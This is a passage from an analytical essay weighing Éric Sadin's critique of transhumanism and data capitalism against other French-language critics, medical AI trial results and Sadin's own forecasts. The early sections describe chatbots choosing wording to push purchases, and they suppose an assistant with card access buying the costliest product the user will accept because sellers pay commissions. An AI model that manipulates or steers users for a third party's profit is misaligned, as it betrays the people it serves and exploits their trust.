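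Generative AI gave the industry of life a new way to collect data and persuade people. In an October 2025 interview with Libération, Sadin used the term "linguistic capitalism" to describe how companies build machines that speak in our place and sell subscriptions to them worldwide. These companies also want to create a close, continuous bond between each person and an artificial "oracle" that offers guidance in every situation. The machines interpret how people express themselves and choose the words most likely to move them. According to Sadin, the main purpose is to get people to buy things. He noted that some users already treat the systems as psychological coaches.

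The mirror needed a camera and had to infer tiredness from a face, whereas people tell a chatbot that they are tired, and often why. The recording, interpretation and advice now happen in one conversation, and the user may experience all of it as help. But the way the company makes money has changed. A company funded by subscriptions gets paid whether or not the user buys any face cream, and it risks losing a customer who feels manipulated. Sadin groups subscriptions and steered purchases together without considering that they might conflict.

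He also told Libération that these systems choose whichever word has most often followed the previous one, and so mainly reproduce what people have already said. That is too simple, because a language model calculates the next word from all the preceding text and can produce sentences that nobody has written before. The commercial argument still holds, because advice does not have to be original to sell something, and a machine that adapts its wording to each listener probably sells more effectively than one that repeats stock phrases.

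Rolland writes in *Quand l'IA devient le consommateur* that AI now anticipates people's needs and acts in their place, as well as guiding their choices. She asks whether software that arranges both decisions and transactions is becoming a consumer itself.

This moves towards Sadin's forecast, but "almost exclusive" is a long way off, since people still shop, read and talk to one another without an assistant. He made a safer prediction to Carmona in 2020, that companies would compete for "presence", each trying to be continually at a person's side, indicating the right thing to do. Apple, Amazon and Microsoft already had rival assistants by then.

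An assistant that acts in a person's place also goes beyond Sadin's scheme of three degrees. In his examples a person usually still performs the final act, such as taking the turning Waze suggests or lifting the box in the warehouse. An assistant with access to a bank card can perform that act itself. The seller then no longer has to persuade anyone at the moment of purchase, and what the assistant buys depends largely on who pays the company that runs it. A company that charges users a monthly fee has a reason to find them the cheapest cream, while one that earns a commission from sellers has a reason to find the most expensive one the user will accept.

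## Does the distraction argument hold?

Sadin's complaint depends on the claim that talk about enhanced humans leaves people less room to examine what data companies are doing now, but he never properly defends it. Neither he nor his critics measure this effect. But several other French-language critics of transhumanism share much of his politics and say more than he does about how the promise of enhancement and the data business are connected.

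### Critics who give the promise a larger role

Rey (2020), in *Le serpenteau transhumaniste*, is as scornful as Sadin of transhumanism's most spectacular promises. He says that immortality and mind uploading (copying a person's mind onto a computer) are not serious ideas, and he blames the metaphor that likens brains to computers. People called the first computers electronic brains and later began to describe the brain as a computer, which made it seem natural to plug the brain into a machine and upgrade it.

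Rey also explains why business might need promises that nobody can keep. He borrows the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard's idea that people once accepted scientific change because they associated it with human emancipation or the life of the mind. That association broke down in the twentieth century, leaving only innovation, which may or may not be progress. More and more people now wonder whether keeping up is worth the effort, which hurts consumption and growth. According to Rey, the promises have to become more extravagant to win these people back.

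This gives companies a motive, which Sadin's argument lacks. But the promise Rey describes attracts people rather than distracting them, because someone who hopes to live to 150 will probably take more interest in health devices. Rey's example is Verily, Google's health subsidiary, which announced in 2017 that it would follow 10,000 people for at least four years, sequence their genomes and have them wear a watch full of sensors. Rey thinks people in such a system become "monitored animals" who depend on whoever recommends and sells the treatments.

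The watch fits Sadin's "industry of life" very well, but Verily's stated aim was to find early signs of disease, and a volunteer could want that without having heard of Ray Kurzweil. Rey shows that Google has been involved in both the promise and the data business, but not that the data business depends on the promise. Mind uploading also seems unlikely to reassure people who are tired of innovation.

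Le Dévédec (2021), a sociologist at HEC Montréal, contradicts Sadin more directly in *« Sans limites »*. He argues that transhumanism is the most radical expression of the pressure capitalist societies put on everyone to optimise their bodies and lives, and is therefore far from marginal. He quotes the sociologists Sébastien Dalgalarrondo and Tristan Fournier, who say that the promise of self-optimisation has colonised daily life, including what people eat and how they sleep. On this view, sleep trackers and the search for immortality belong to the same culture, so a critic who studies one also learns about the other.

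Le Dévédec agrees with Sadin about what people lose. When technology lifts a natural limit, he argues, people come to depend on a large technical system and private companies, over which they have little political control. But Le Dévédec refuses to defend human nature against technology, because he thinks appeals to a fixed human essence take the question out of politics, just as transhumanism does. He is concerned instead with people's power to set their own rules together, and with living bodies that wear out, as in burnout. This seems a sturdier basis for criticism than Sadin's appeal to a natural capacity for judgement, since doctors can at least observe exhaustion. Le Dévédec's evidence for a causal link is thin, though. He says it is no accident that transhumanism became famous while companies were turning living things into merchandise, but the two could have happened at the same time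 without one causing the other.

Fauvel (2024), in *Le transhumanisme au service de l’idéologie du travail*, comes closest to a real distraction argument. He borrows Ellul's "ideology of work", the belief that work is the highest value in life, and treats transhumanism as propaganda for it. He argues that under neoliberalism people learn to see themselves as capital that they must keep improving. Suppose an office worker buys a drug that helps her concentrate. Her employer gets more work from her, and the drug company gets part of her wages. Fauvel calls this a double surplus value, because business profits both from her work and from her efforts to get better at it.

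The worker also adapts herself to her job when she might have joined her colleagues to change it. Fauvel thinks this is how the hope of transforming oneself replaces the hope of transforming society. So the promise diverts people from political action in general, not specifically from what companies do with data. Fauvel argues mainly from theory, often in the conditional, and doesn't report on any workers who have bought enhancements. He also says that transhumanists' faith in technology tends to make them indifferent to the politics behind it, which is hard to reconcile with the declaration against inequality that some of them signed in Paris in 2014.

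None of these critics would tell readers to ignore transhumanism. Rey moves from immortality to Verily's watch in a few pages, so a reader interested in immortality will also learn about the watch. That counts against Sadin's assumption that the two subjects compete for attention, although newspaper readers may learn less from a headline about living to 130.

### Modest enhancement and actual transhumanists

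In November 2025, Catalán interviewed the Spanish philosopher of science Antonio Diéguez for the Telefónica foundation magazine Telos (*Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables*). Diéguez shares Sadin's low opinion of the industry's prophets. He calls eternal life pure science fiction and says entrepreneurs make such promises largely because they need funding.

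But Diéguez thinks that more modest enhancement is possible and partly under way. Scientists have had some success in rejuvenating mice, and Altos Labs in California has billions of dollars to pursue similar work in humans, although clinical trials have so far had modest results. He also reports that many scientists think people could live to 150 or longer, but this forecast deserves the same caution as Kurzweil's. Brain–machine interfaces already help some severely paralysed patients communicate through a computer. Diéguez wants neither a free market in enhancements nor a complete ban.

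Diéguez thinks the main danger is that a rich elite would buy biological advantages before prices fell. If he is right, people who followed Sadin's advice and treated the whole subject as delirium would be badly prepared to stop it.

Diéguez also weakens Sadin's contrast between a fantastic future and a profitable present. He expects people to control their phones by thought within a few years, using electrodes on the skull, and he mentions that many countries are considering "neurorights" laws to keep the mind private. Such electrodes would be an enhancement that companies could also use to collect data. In the same interview he discusses privacy and the use of copyrighted work to train language models, so a conversation about transhumanism again covered the business that Sadin thinks transhumanism obscures.

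Dorthe raises a different objection in his doctoral thesis for the universities of Lausanne and Paris 1. He says that public debate almost never presents transhumanism as a movement of activists organised into associations, and instead attributes it vaguely to distant powers such as Silicon Valley. Sadin did this in 2020, when he spoke of the transhumanism that Silicon Valley promotes. During his fieldwork, Dorthe found that transhumanists were more like an audience for technological promises than like engineers who mistake their dreams for reality. They often found the devices they owned annoying, but valued them as clues to the future.

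This doesn't affect Sadin's description of the companies, but it does mean he needs better evidence before he calls their beliefs "transhumanism". If transhumanists are the promise's most devoted audience, it should also distract them the most. But the signatories in Paris were thinking about inequality, although this doesn't prove they were thinking about data.

Dorthe also complains that people who argue about transhumanism treat technical objects as mere background. This applies less to Sadin than to most, since navigation apps and warehouse sensors are central to his case, though he rarely describes one for more than a sentence.

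### Whether Sadin overestimates the companies

Sutherland's complaint that Sadin takes the industry's boasts at face value also applies to Sadin's account of the data business. Sadin doesn't believe the companies when they promise benefits, and in 2020 he called their enthusiastic talk about AI an imposture. But he mostly believes them when they claim to understand and steer human behaviour. Sutherland thinks the severity of Sadin's criticism brings him close to Silicon Valley's own disingenuous rhetoric. If the software is less powerful than its sellers say, the business that Sadin thinks deserves our attention may be partly hype as well. The objection is weaker in a warehouse, where an employer can discipline people even with a mediocre system.

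Sutherland also objects that Sadin attributes a single purpose to the industry. In 2018 Sadin described an "implacable alliance" of industry, politicians, much of the academic world and various interest groups, all working to destroy society's founding principles. Sutherland instead sees companies with competing and often cynical motives, each trying to make money and, if possible, become a monopoly.

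This criticism is fair to the four books from 2013 to 2018 that Sutherland examines, but less fair to Sadin's later statements. In his October 2025 interview with Libération, he said that each member of the coalition behind AI had its own reason for joining, from profits for the technology companies to convenience for the users. The distraction argument requires only that people with such different motives produce a common result, which they can do without a common plan.

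The criticism of Sadin's humanism is harder to answer. According to Sutherland, he measures technology against a self-sufficient human being who has never existed, so any tool, institution or policy can look like an obstacle to freedom, and it becomes difficult to say what is special about AI. Sadin makes this worse by announcing so many historic ruptures, with phrases like "for the first time in history", that readers lose track of which one matters. His later books also appeal to a human core that history cannot corrupt, although Sutherland notes that in 2009 Sadin mocked thinkers such as Rousseau and Heidegger for naively believing in one.

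Sadin doesn't need such a high standard to criticise the companies. He could compare a warehouse worker directed by sensors with one who can argue with a foreman, and ask which has more say over the job. His scheme of inciting, imperative and coercive systems already lends itself to such comparisons.

The critic Thibault Le Texier, whom Sutherland quotes, objected in 2014–2015 that Sadin was "more declamatory than argumentative" and that his books resembled science-fiction essays more than rigorous analysis. Le Texier wrote this before *La Silicolonisation du monde* appeared, but the criticism also fits much of Sadin's later work. When Sadin says that people submit to the judgement of their apps, he illustrates the claim but doesn't test it. His argument about transhumanism has the same weakness. He could have begun to test it by counting articles on immortality and articles on data collection.

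### Refusal, and who can afford it

Sadin wants people to turn their attention to the present so that they can resist. In 2018 he rejected answering Silicon Valley's utopia with another one, and called for "a multitude of concrete, sustained, and cumulative acts" in the places where abuses happen. Sutherland reports that these acts are nearly always refusals by individuals or groups, outside party politics, in fields such as work, education and law.

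David Forest, writing in a French law journal in 2019, replied that relying on individual refusal leaves everyone to manage their own affairs and so leads back to the "anti-political discourse of big tech". His objection is strongest in the workplace, where Sadin's complaint is also strongest. A shopper can decline to buy a connected mirror, but a warehouse worker who ignores the sensors may lose her job. She needs a union or a labour law, and Sadin says little about how individual refusals would produce either.

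Sadin has since tried to be more practical. His counter-summit in February 2025 was a collective effort in which private and public employees, journalists and people in cultural jobs described what AI was doing to their work. He says it drew a crowd but the excitement then died down, so he ended his 2025 book with a guide that sets out seven demands and seven types of action.

Sébastien Navarro reviewed the book warmly in *L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur* (À contretemps), but had the impression that Sadin no longer really believed in these demands. He quotes the introduction, where Sadin says that once people give up some of their faculties, there is no way back except at the margins and through fierce determination. Navarro also teases Sadin for idealising a humanist past and points out that the old school of chalk and blackboards taught obedience as well as critical thinking.

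Sutherland offers the best defence of Sadin, although most of his article is critical. He thinks present conditions largely support Sadin's pessimism, and praises him for refusing to treat new technology as natural or inevitable. He also finds Sadin's books far more concrete than those of earlier French theorists such as Jean Baudrillard and Paul Virilio. Sadin describes himself as a whistle-blower who gathers scattered signs, and a whistle-blower may be right to raise the alarm before anyone has done a proper study. That excuses some of his declamatory style, though less so after more than fifteen years of books.

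### The pandemic and the hospital

In the May 2020 interview that IHU Unisinos (2020) translated, Eduardo Febbro remarked that AI and information technology had been useless in every phase of the pandemic. "Absolutely!" Sadin replied. He went on to speak only about surveillance and early warning, so it would be unfair to hold him to everything Febbro said. But earlier he had claimed more broadly that nothing was less plausible than the idea that AI would solve a great many individual and collective problems, and that its miracle was for industry and not for us.

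Medical research has since produced evidence against his argument. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial funded by the government and cancer organisations. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

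The researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per thousand women screened with AI and 1.76 per thousand screened without it. The rate with AI was 12 per cent lower, but Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers' warning that the trial was too small to show that AI was better on this measure.

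Microsoft had already reported a larger difference in diagnosis. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, announced that the company's system MAI-DxO had solved up to 85 per cent of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. The test used published case records, not patients in a clinic.

These results show that Sadin was wrong to dismiss AI's medical promise so broadly, because AI helped Swedish women, and not just "industry", by finding their cancers earlier. The results can't show whether AI was useful against a virus in 2020.

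Sadin's deeper worry remains, and the results may even strengthen it, because doctors will find it harder to overrule a system that is usually right. In the Swedish trial, software took over part of the work that a second radiologist used to do. Sadin objects to this kind of transfer of judgement, but patients gained from it. He would have to explain why human practice in judging matters more than the extra cancers found, or accept that some transfers are good and say how to recognise them. His three degrees of pressure measure how hard a system pushes people, so they don't help decide whether it should.

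### Sadin's own forecasts

Sadin told Febbro in 2020 that there was no place for futurological projections and that people should be done with the talk of promises. In 2025 he told Libération that the age of humanoid robots would soon arrive, and that these robots, equipped with sensors and generative AI, would carry out many daily tasks. He also predicted that people would soon be unable to tell artificial images from real ones, and that a hurricane was about to hit employment.

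These statements can reasonably be reconciled by distinguishing a promise, which gives people a reason to wait for something good, from a warning, which gives them a reason to act to prevent something bad. Sadin's claim that people have "two or three years" left to assert themselves is a warning, because the outcome depends on what they do. Even the politics of the present that he recommended in 2020 requires some idea of where present trends lead.

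Sadin's prediction about humanoid robots is harder to reconcile with the distraction argument. He gives no condition under which the robots won't arrive, and the companies that hope to sell them predict much the same thing. In 2016 he argued that futurology helps the industry by making its projects look legitimate. A critic who announces that robots will soon be in every home may help the industry in the same way, even if he opposes them.

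His forecast about jobs is a bigger problem for his argument. In 2020 he complained that such forecasts crowded out discussion of the management methods AI had already brought into companies. Five years later he predicted mass job losses himself, on the grounds that more than 70 per cent of the world's jobs are in services, a figure that fits rich countries much better than the world as a whole. He may be right about the jobs, but by his own earlier standard, such a dramatic forecast draws attention away from how AI is already used to manage warehouse workers.
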